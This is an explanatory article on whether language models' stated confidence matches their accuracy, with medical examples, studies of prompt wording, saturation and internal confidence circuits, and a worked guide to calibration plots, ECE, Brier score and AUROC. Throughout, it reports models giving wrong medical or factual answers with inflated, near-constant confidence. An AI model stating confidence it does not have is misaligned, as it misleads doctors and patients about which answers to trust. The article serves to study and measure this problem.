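# Calibration plots and consistency checks for the stated confidence of language models, with evidence from medicine

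## What does it mean for a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy?

Users can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give a number for how likely its answer is to be right. That number is the model's stated confidence. Some researchers call it verbalised confidence, a term that also covers doubt expressed in words ("probably", "I am not sure"). Doctors and patients already put medical questions to these systems, and if they could trust the number, they could use it to decide which answers to look up before acting.

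Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, present the case of a 24-year-old woman, 28 weeks pregnant, who comes to an emergency department with fever and chills. Staff collect a specimen to test for Lyme disease. Asked for the next best step, one model recommended tetracycline, an antibiotic that doctors avoid in pregnancy. Amoxicillin would have been safe and effective. If the model had also said it was 90 per cent sure, the wrong answer alone would not make that figure false, because anyone who is 90 per cent sure expects to be wrong one time in ten. A correct answer would not have proved the figure true either.

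A model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, or is calibrated, when a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Calibration is a property of a large set of answers rather than a single one, so it can only be checked against a record, such as the model's answers to a few hundred medical questions on which it wrote "90 per cent". If about 90 in every 100 of those answers are right, the figure means what a reader would take it to mean. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident at that level.

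Two checks test a model's stated confidence. A calibration plot groups many answers by stated confidence and shows what share of each group was right. A consistency heatmap is a coloured grid that shows how much a model's answers agree when someone repeats or rewords the question. Unlike the plot, the heatmap needs no answer key, so it can also cover questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

### Rain forecasts

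The idea of checking stated confidence against accuracy comes from meteorology. Historians long credited W. E. Cooke's 1906 work as the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, but *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) traces parts of the reasoning further back. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecast chance of rain was 80 per cent or more, it rained half the time. It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecaster had some skill, but the probabilities needed adjusting. The US National Weather Service began including a chance of rain in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965 (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*). *Reliability of Subjective Probability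 Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) gave evidence that forecasters could produce such probabilities reliably.

Weather forecasters can soon check a rain gauge to see whether it rained, but the event still needs a careful definition. Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 forecasters and found that many had their own interpretation of "precipitation" or its probability, and often used it instead of the official one. Correctness is harder to establish in medicine. Kim, Jeong and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT's cancer treatment advice in which three oncologists agreed fully on only 61.9 per cent of cases. For the rest, there is no agreed verdict to check a stated confidence of 90 per cent against. Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice exam questions because they have an answer key, but they are a somewhat artificial test.

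### Calibration and discrimination

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without helping a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 70 per cent of questions and writes "70 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated. But out of 1,000 answers, the 300 wrong ones have the same figure as the 700 right ones, so a doctor couldn't use it to decide which answers to check.

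This model lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. For example, it might write "95 per cent" on every right answer and "90 per cent" on every wrong one. None of the answers marked "90 per cent" would then be right, when about nine in ten should be.

Brier gave an example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best to say "30 per cent" every time. Those forecasts would match the frequency of rain but would not help someone planning a picnic. Brier concluded that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent, because those forecasts are the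 most useful.

Which property matters more depends on the use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment, because it does not show whether the numbers themselves are meaningful. That seems right for a patient who reads "90 per cent" on a screen. But a hospital that wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to a doctor needs a good ranking, and it would send the same answers even if every number were 20 points too high.

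A model can have either property and still often be wrong. For example, a model that gets half its answers right and writes "50 per cent" on all of them is calibrated. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a stronger theoretical result by Kalai and Vempala that, under certain assumptions about the data, a language model with calibrated predictions of the next word must give some probability to false facts. A model with a good calibration score can still make many avoidable errors if it never withholds an answer when its confidence is low.

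### Three sources of a confidence figure

So far, confidence has meant a figure that the model writes. Researchers also derive it in two other ways, from how far the model's repeated answers agree and from the probabilities it computes while generating text. This three-way division is the usual one, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) takes it from a 2024 survey by Geng and colleagues. Papers do not always make clear which kind of confidence they mean.

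Stated confidence is the easiest measure of a model's confidence to obtain. It takes one extra line in the prompt, works on almost any task and needs no access to the model's internals.

Token probability does need that access. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it computes a probability for each possible next token before one is chosen. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If a drug name splits into three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is about 0.65. Longer answers score lower because more probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often correct for length. In this example they would take the cube root, which gives 0.87. The model's "confidence" in the same answer is therefore 0.65 or 0.87, depending on whether it is corrected for length. People who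 run an open model on their own computers can read these probabilities, but a doctor typing into a chat window cannot.

Measuring agreement only requires asking the same question repeatedly. If seven out of ten replies name amoxicillin, the agreement score is 0.7. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for a date and told to reply only if it knew, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. A user who asked once would have seen a single definite date and no sign that it was unreliable.

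Some methods combine these sources of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin to write its confidence as a decimal, then averages over the possible next digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Each digit stands for the middle of its band, so a 9 counts as 0.95 and an 8 as 0.85. If the model gives the 9 a probability of 0.6 and the 8 a probability of 0.4, the result is 0.91. The same paper uses the label "self-consistency" for a method that samples several answers (four by default), picks the most common one and averages the stated confidence of the replies that gave it. This average doesn't measure how often the replies agree. If only three of the four replies gave the same answer, the method would still report 0.95 as long as each of those three stated a confidence of 0.95.

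There is no consensus on which source of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects the conflicting results. In one 2023 comparison, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. A 2024 study favoured token probability on less common questions, and another from that year favoured agreement over stated confidence. The paper itself finds that the best source can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same, which may explain some of the conflict. *Extending Minimal Pairs* argues for token probability on principle, since it comes straight from the model's learned distribution and does not rely on the model to report its own uncertainty accurately. The practical reason to test stated confidence is that users read the generated text and not the probabilities behind it, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense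 point out. They also note that a model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other.

A clinician also can't look up how well calibrated a model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each report gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration, although OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 had included it. The researchers offer this as an illustration and not a full survey, but the models they chose are among the most widely used.

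### Hallucination, in general and in medicine

Hallucination is the usual word for output that reads as fact but is false or unsupported. Kim, Jeong and colleagues define medical hallucination as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content", and add elsewhere in the paper that the content could harm clinical decisions and patients. They give two reasons for treating medical cases separately. The errors arise in tasks such as diagnosis, treatment planning and reading laboratory results, where they can directly affect care. The errors also use correct clinical vocabulary and seem coherently argued, so it may take an expert to notice them.

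The five categories in their taxonomy are factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, invented sources or guidelines, and incomplete reasoning. In one example, a speech transcription system inserted a nonexistent medicine, "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", into the words of a person who had not mentioned any medicine. In a hypothetical case, a model recommends amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. They also tested models on a benchmark of medical hallucinations and had physicians annotate answers about case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Having the model reason step by step or letting it search for information reduced hallucination but did not eliminate it.

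This definition is broad, and others in medicine are at least as broad. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* sorts medical hallucinations into seven categories, including failure to follow instructions. Outside medicine, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) counts any output as a hallucination if it implies something false according to an agreed reference picture of the world. Neither definition depends on how sure the model sounded.

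Other researchers think the definition of hallucination should include confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats hallucinations as a special case of error, "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes them as inaccurate statements in a highly confident tone, but its formal definition tests only whether the output agrees with the input or with outside knowledge. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for the strict definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They argue that a wrong answer is less dangerous when it comes with a warning, and that counting errors with and without warnings together hides this difference. They also divide confident errors by whether some rewording of the question produces the right answer. In their audit of 91 papers, only 35 per cent defined hallucination as a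 confident or plausible error. Yet of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, and just four said their own work had done so.

The choice of definition affects whether stated confidence appears to detect hallucinations. Suppose a model wrongly answers "tetracycline, 30 per cent". The broad definition counts this as a hallucination, detected by its low stated confidence, but the strict definition does not, because the model expressed doubt. Under the strict definition, low stated confidence can never detect a hallucination, because any error given with low confidence is excluded. Two teams could therefore run the same model on the same questions, agree about every answer, and still report opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence detects hallucinations.

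Kim, Gal and colleagues treat a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. "I don't know" is clearly uncertain under that rule, but "60 per cent" could fall either way, so applying the rule to numbers requires a cut-off. The broad definition is easier to use for a calibration plot, because every answer can be marked right or wrong regardless of its confidence, and the confidence of the wrong ones examined afterwards. The strict camp's worry still applies to any total calculated this way. When Kim, Gal and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors flagged openly uncertain responses more often than confident errors. A respectable overall detection rate can therefore hide a poor one for confident errors, which give a doctor no reason to double-check.

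## How is a confidence figure obtained from a model, and what is it worth?

A model can give different confidence figures for the same answer, depending on how it is asked. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested seven wordings of the request for confidence, some with a different scale and others with a different key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"). These changes moved the figure more than rewording the request for an answer did, with scores of 0.913 and 0.986 respectively on the paper's robustness measure, where higher means steadier.

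Researchers began asking models for such figures a few years ago, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises the early work. Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write probabilities that tracked its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether a proposed answer was correct and read off the probability of the token "true". Tian and colleagues (2023) found that written figures were better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that the written figures still tended to be too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty.

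### Choices in the prompt

The simplest method is to ask the model for its answer and a confidence figure together. The alternative is to give the model the question and its earlier answer in a second call and ask only for the figure. The second call doesn't produce a fresh assessment. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a model's internal state depends only on the text so far, so pasting the answer back in recreates the state the model was in when it wrote the answer.

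A model's stated confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer appears to be its own or the user's. Chat systems mark each stretch of text as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, and placed an answer in one turn or the other. Across six models, the average stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. With a scale of words from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. They suggest presenting the answer as the user's, which requires nothing extra. However, they asked about all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and the model would not have chosen many of them. The effect could differ in size for answers that a model actually gives.

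Most prompts ask for a number from 0 to 100, but models mostly use a few high values, a pattern usually called saturation. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common figures made up 78 to 92 per cent of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68 per cent of questions, and was right on 79 per cent of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85 per cent of the time when it did.

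Asking for confidence on a 0–20 scale instead of 0–100 helps a little. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to what the model's performance on the task would allow (1 is ideal). GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on the 0–20 scale and 0.92 on 0–100, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.89 and 0.82. A 0–5 scale was too coarse and did worst. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread the figures out, because they stayed near the top. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21 per cent of a model's replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. The figures models give seem to reflect, in part, a habit of writing round numbers, whatever the scale means.

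Different formats for stating confidence can disagree about which of a model's answers are doubtful. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three formats on five small Qwen2.5 models: a 0–100 figure, five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlation was 0.13 between figures and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between figures and passing, all below the minimum of 0.60 set in their plan.

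The passing test had explicit stakes of one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. At 90 per cent confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points, and passing is the better choice only when confidence is below two-thirds. Of the 15,000 confidence figures the models wrote, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27 per cent of the questions that received those high figures. Either the stated figure or the decision to pass, or both, must have been a poor guide to the model's chance of being right.

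Evidence is mixed on whether a model should reason before it gives a figure. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which studied models that grade other answers, got the best results with a 0–100 range and a prompt that allowed for uncertainty in the reasoning. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a model's forecast was largely settled before its reasoning began. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report that asking for a solution and a figure in one prompt makes miscalibration worse, and call this "reasoning contamination". The name is a little misleading, because their combined prompt asks for the figure before the solution. Their result is a reason not to ask for both at once, but is weaker evidence on whether to reason first.

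The last choice is whether to ask the model for one answer or several candidates. A model asked for a single answer to the Lyme disease question might write "tetracycline, 90". If it had to list three drugs with a probability for each, it would have to leave some probability for amoxicillin. Miao and Ungar credit this listing method to Tian and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues instead sampled several separate replies and combined their confidence figures.

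### A preregistered test of seven small models

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tests whether stated confidence carries enough information to be worth calibrating. Cacioli publicly fixed the hypotheses and pass marks on 15 April 2026. Seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, answered 524 trivia questions. The prompt told them to answer and then "state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100". The software always chose the model's most likely next token, so a rerun would give the same replies.

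On average, 91.7 per cent of the models' confidence figures were 95 or higher; the prediction had been more than 60 per cent. The lowest share for any model was 72.4 per cent. The models answered only 59 to 76 per cent of the questions correctly. Two of them never gave a confidence figure below 50 in more than 500 replies.

The figures did carry a little information. Cacioli also calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Confidence averaged over the seven models also tracked question difficulty, with a correlation of 0.50. But the ranking within each model depended on the few replies below the ceiling, and Cacioli argues that no system can act on a signal that is identical for 97 per cent of inputs.

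With a second prompt, the models had to state their confidence as one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Cacioli had predicted that at least two of the models that failed with numbers would pass with categories. None did, and their answers became much worse. Accuracy fell below 5 per cent in five models, and to 0.2 per cent in the worst. Llama 3.1 still got 65 per cent right, but the software could read only 31 per cent of its replies. A version of DeepSeek-R1 got 25 per cent right, and 13.5 per cent of its replies were readable.

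The wording of that prompt is probably part of the explanation. It told the model to classify "the answer above", but it was a system prompt, which comes before the question, so there was no answer above it. It also forbade any reasoning or explanation, which Cacioli suggests as a possible cause, along with the ten-category format and the category names. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoided the problem by using a similar ten-category scale in a separate call, after showing the model its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues did the same with the larger Gemma 3 27B, which used both ends of the scale and reached an AUROC of 0.71, so word categories can work if the model is asked for them after it has answered.

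### The validity screen

Cacioli judged the models with a screen borrowed from clinical psychology. Before interpreting a personality questionnaire, a psychologist checks whether the person ticked "true" for every item. The equivalent check for a model starts with a two-by-two table, shown below with invented numbers for a model that gets 350 of 524 questions right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
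| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence of 50 or more | a = 345 | b = 170 |
| Confidence below 50 | c = 5 | d = 4 |

The version used in April goes through these steps in order:

1. If the model uses fewer than three different figures, or more than 95 per cent of replies fall on one side of 50, the signal is invalid.
2. If any cell holds fewer than five answers, there is too little data for a verdict.
3. If one side of 50 holds at least 95 per cent of replies, record a warning.
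4. Work out the share of right answers with low confidence, c/(a + c). The signal is invalid if this is at least 0.50 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.40.
5. Work out the share of wrong answers with high confidence, b/(b + d). The signal is invalid if this is at least 0.95 and the lower end of its interval is above 0.90.
6. Subtract the share of wrong answers with low confidence from the share of right answers with low confidence. A result above 0.05, with an interval that excludes zero, means that confidence points the wrong way, and the signal is invalid.
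7. Report the correlation between confidence and correctness, which does not affect the verdict.

A signal that crosses a threshold without meeting the condition on its interval is "indeterminate", and one that crosses none is "valid". In the example, 515 of the 524 replies (98 per cent) are on the high side, so the model fails at step 1. This matters because 170 of its 174 errors (98 per cent) carry high confidence, so a rule that sent every answer with confidence below 50 to a doctor would catch only four errors. All seven real models also failed at step 1.

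Cacioli limits the result to small models, trivia questions, compressed copies of the models and one minimal numeric prompt. A model that fails here might pass with a fuller prompt, and failure does not show that the model lacks internal information about its own accuracy.

*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) presented a corrected version of the screen in November. It withdraws the evidence that the April paper had cited for the screen's validity, because that evidence compared the screen with a measure calculated from the same answers. It also excludes replies where the model declined to answer, since the earlier software had recorded some of these as confident errors. The new version drops the first two steps and requires each share to be based on at least ten answers. A "valid" rating now requires positive evidence that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.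 In simulations, the rule used just before that change had passed, about half the time, a model that kept a random 80 per cent of its answers.

The November paper also shows how much the verdict depends on the cut. Cacioli applied the screen to the stated confidence of 33 models on MMLU questions. With a cut at 50, 24 were invalid, but with a cut between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were valid. The April verdict therefore means that the figures are useless as a warning with a cut at 50, and some of the seven might have passed with a higher one. Passing is still a low bar, since Gemma 3 12B was valid at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, which is practically chance. Cacioli recommends choosing one cut in advance, ideally the one the finished system will use.

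Saturation also occurs in larger models. The median model in the MMLU data stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91 per cent of questions, and MedGemma, Google's medical model, gives nearly constant confidence. But the average AUROC over the 33 models was 0.697, so small differences near the top of the scale often help to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Where the figure comes from

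Some researchers have studied how the confidence figure arises inside a model. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each token every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read these activations, or change them and observe the effect on the output.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence when asked for it, or forms an estimate while answering and retrieves it later. They found a stored estimate at the line break straight after the answer. When they replaced the activations there with ones from a low-confidence question, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. They also blocked the position that produces the figure from drawing on the question and answer, which changed about 10 per cent of the figures, no more than a control did. Blocking that position from drawing on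 the line break changed up to 21 per cent. They consider retrieval the main way the model produces the figure, but perhaps not the only one.

The stored estimate contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

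Miao and Ungar studied how stated confidence relates to accuracy inside smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times to find its true success rate. They then looked for a direction in the model's activations (a weighted sum of the activation values) that predicted this rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second direction predicted the confidence the model stated. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that stayed below 0.04, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

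The apparent separation between the two signals depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar instead compared average activations for high and low cases, the similarity reached +0.26 under a prompt that asked only for confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution, which they present as evidence of reasoning contamination.

A steering experiment tested whether the confidence direction controls the figure a model states. It used 11 prompts to push the model towards different confidence levels, and took the average difference in activations between the model's high-confidence and low-confidence replies. Stated confidence rose when this difference was added to the activations and fell when it was subtracted. Mistral-7B's average confidence on mathematics problems was 65 per cent without steering, 23 per cent with strong negative steering and 99 per cent with strong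 positive steering.

The accuracy signal then determined how far to steer on each question. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The final confidence figure is an average over 50 steered replies, and the method needs access to the model's activations.

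Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly with high confidence, swapped in the correct answer and traced what changed inside the models. A small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers, was responsible for most of the high confidence. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of the models' internal preference for high figures over low ones. The circuit was much the same across three sets of questions, and it responded to the answer in the text largely regardless of whether that answer was right.

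Adjusting the ten most important components cut Llama's ECE on questions about obscure and well-known facts from 0.570 to as little as 0.018. But ECE can fall even as confidence becomes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A milder adjustment gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome) of 0.146, compared with 0.161 for the stronger adjustment. The stronger adjustment may have reduced some useful differences in confidence between answers.

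Training seems to contribute to the inflation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after instruction tuning, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the answer options. Tuning made the models more accurate but added 13 points to their ECE, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. Stated confidence was also worse calibrated after tuning. Some researchers therefore train models against saturation instead of rewording the prompt.

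Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* largely agrees. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes stated confidence as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible, with little grading in between. But a signal that predicts errors may partly reflect which kinds of question are hard, rather than the model's awareness of its own limits. Ghosh and colleagues trained similar detectors to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the detector at the earliest layer where it worked.

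### Hedging words

To put hedging phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely" on a calibration plot, researchers have to turn them into numbers. The easy way is to fix the numbers in advance. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave their seven labels evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so "somewhat high" counted as 0.67. This method assumes that the model uses the words as the researcher would.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured what each hedging phrase, such as "I think", means when a given model uses it. They sampled further answers to the same question and had another model judge whether each one contradicted the hedged sentence. If two out of ten did, the sentence scored 0.8. The number for "I think" is the average score of the sentences in which the model used it on that set of questions. This number measures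 agreement among the model's answers, so a phrase can score highly even if the model repeats the same wrong answer every time.

The test covered 13 models and 11 datasets. The numbers assigned to confidence phrases held up fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a phrase that meant 0.8 on one kind of question could easily mean about 0.55 on another.

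Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across datasets, at 0.12, but its phrases also differed very little in value. Nearly identical values will transfer well across datasets but give the reader little information.

For most models, the order of the phrases looked more stable across datasets largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase of its own. Without it, the correlation between rankings on different datasets dropped from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. In most of the models they reported, a reader can learn something from whether the model hedged at all, but much less from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

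## How is a calibration plot drawn and read?

A calibration plot is a graph of accuracy against stated confidence. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023) trace it to Hallenbeck (1920), who sorted six months of rain forecasts into probability bands, such as 10 to 20 per cent, and listed how often it had rained in each band. Later meteorologists turned such tables into graphs. Researchers now group a model's answers by stated confidence and measure how often the answers in each group are right.

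An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and uses only three confidence figures:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 25 | 17 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| All (average 0.86) | 100 | 74 | 26 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

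### Drawing the plot

1. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
2. Sort the answers by stated confidence and divide them into groups, called bins. Ten bins of equal width is a common default. The invented model uses only three figures, so each figure can have its own bin.
3. For each bin, work out the average stated confidence and the accuracy.
4. Plot one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.
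5. Draw the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence.
6. Draw a vertical bar through each point to show its margin of error.
7. Underneath, add a histogram of the number of answers in each bin.

The invented model has points at (0.95, 0.80), (0.80, 0.68) and (0.60, 0.60). Some researchers plot each point at the midpoint of its bin instead of at the average confidence, which can shift the point. With ten equal bins, a confidence of exactly 0.80 falls on an edge, so the software may put it in the bin centred on 0.75 or the one centred on 0.85. The model's gap at that level would then appear to be 0.07 or 0.17 instead of 0.12.

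### Reading the shape

Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The invented model is right on 80 per cent of the answers it marks "95 per cent", so the point for those answers is 15 percentage points too low. Points above the diagonal mean underconfidence, as when answers marked "60 per cent" are right 80 per cent of the time.

The slope matters as well as the height. If the line is flat, accuracy is the same at every level of stated confidence, so stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A flat line usually crosses the diagonal, and the model is underconfident to the left of the crossing and overconfident to the right. The invented model's line rises slowly. From the lowest confidence level to the highest, stated confidence increases by 35 points but accuracy by only 20.

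With a saturated model, nearly all the answers sit in a single cluster at the right-hand edge. The plot then supports only one real comparison, between the confidence the model usually states and its accuracy at that confidence. Any points further left may each rest on only three or four answers, though the line joining them looks just as solid. The histogram shows how many answers are behind each point, so a plot without one is hard to trust.

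### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

The ECE condenses the plot into one number, the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For the invented model, this is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.12. This equals the difference between the overall averages, 0.86 and 0.74, because no point is above the diagonal.

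*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a highly accurate model can get a deceptively low expected calibration error (ECE) by being confident in every answer.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and its stated confidence, so it needs no bins. A right answer at 0.95 contributes (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025, while a wrong one contributes (0 − 0.95)² = 0.9025. In the example, the squared differences at the three confidence levels total 10.95, 5.80 and 3.60. Dividing their sum by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.2035.

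The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score only by giving the true probability. If an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, stating 80 per cent gives an expected score of 0.16, and stating 95 per cent raises it to 0.1825.

The Brier score also mixes calibration with discrimination, and a formula due to Murphy separates them. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, give it in this form:

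Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the weighted average of the squared distances from the diagonal. Despite its name, lower is better. Here it is 0.60 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.12² + 0.15 × 0² = 0.0171.
- Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 0.74. Higher is better. Here it is 0.60 × 0.06² + 0.25 × 0.06² + 0.15 × 0.14² = 0.0060.
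- Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy: 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924.

The three parts give 0.0171 − 0.0060 + 0.1924 = 0.2035, the same value as before. The two values match exactly only when all the answers in a bin have the same stated confidence.

A model that wrote "74 per cent" on every answer would have zero reliability error and zero resolution, and so a Brier score of 0.1924. The invented model varies its figures but scores worse, at 0.2035. Correcting its figures perfectly would lower the score to 0.1864, only slightly better than the constant model's. Most of the Brier score comes from the difficulty of the questions, so scores from two sets of questions should not be compared without allowing for difficulty.

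Real forecasts can fail in the same way. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and found that a leading European forecasting system scored worse (0.266) than a constant forecast at the observed frequency of rain would have (0.244). Two statistical methods did better and were almost equally well calibrated, with reliability terms of 0.018 and 0.017. But one had nearly twice the resolution of the other (0.056 against 0.030), which made it the more useful forecast.

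The AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The example has 74 × 26 = 1,924 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 774 of them and the two tie in 766, so the AUROC is (774 + 383) ÷ 1,924 = 0.60. About 40 per cent of the pairs tie because the model uses so few different confidence values.

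### How much a single point can show

Each point is an estimate from a limited number of answers. A common way to show the margin of error is the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small bins than the textbook formula. If all 15 answers in a bin are right, for instance, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the accuracy were known to be exactly 100 per cent. For an observed accuracy p from n answers, with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the Wilson interval is:

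(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the 60 answers at 0.95, the interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.88. All of it is below 0.95, so the model is very probably overconfident at that level, by about 7 to 27 percentage points. The 15 answers at 0.60 have an interval from 0.36 to 0.80. Their point is exactly on the diagonal, but this is weak evidence of good calibration because the true accuracy could easily be 0.45 or 0.75. The interval for the answers at 0.80 runs from 0.48 to 0.83, which just includes 0.80, so we can't firmly conclude whether the model is well calibrated at that level either.

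The intervals also overlap heavily with one another. A hundred answers are too few to establish that this model is right more often when it states 95 per cent confidence than when it states 60 per cent. The AUROC supports the same conclusion, because its 95 per cent interval, roughly 0.48 to 0.72, includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. Narrowing the margin in the top bin to 5 percentage points either way would take about 250 answers in that bin alone.

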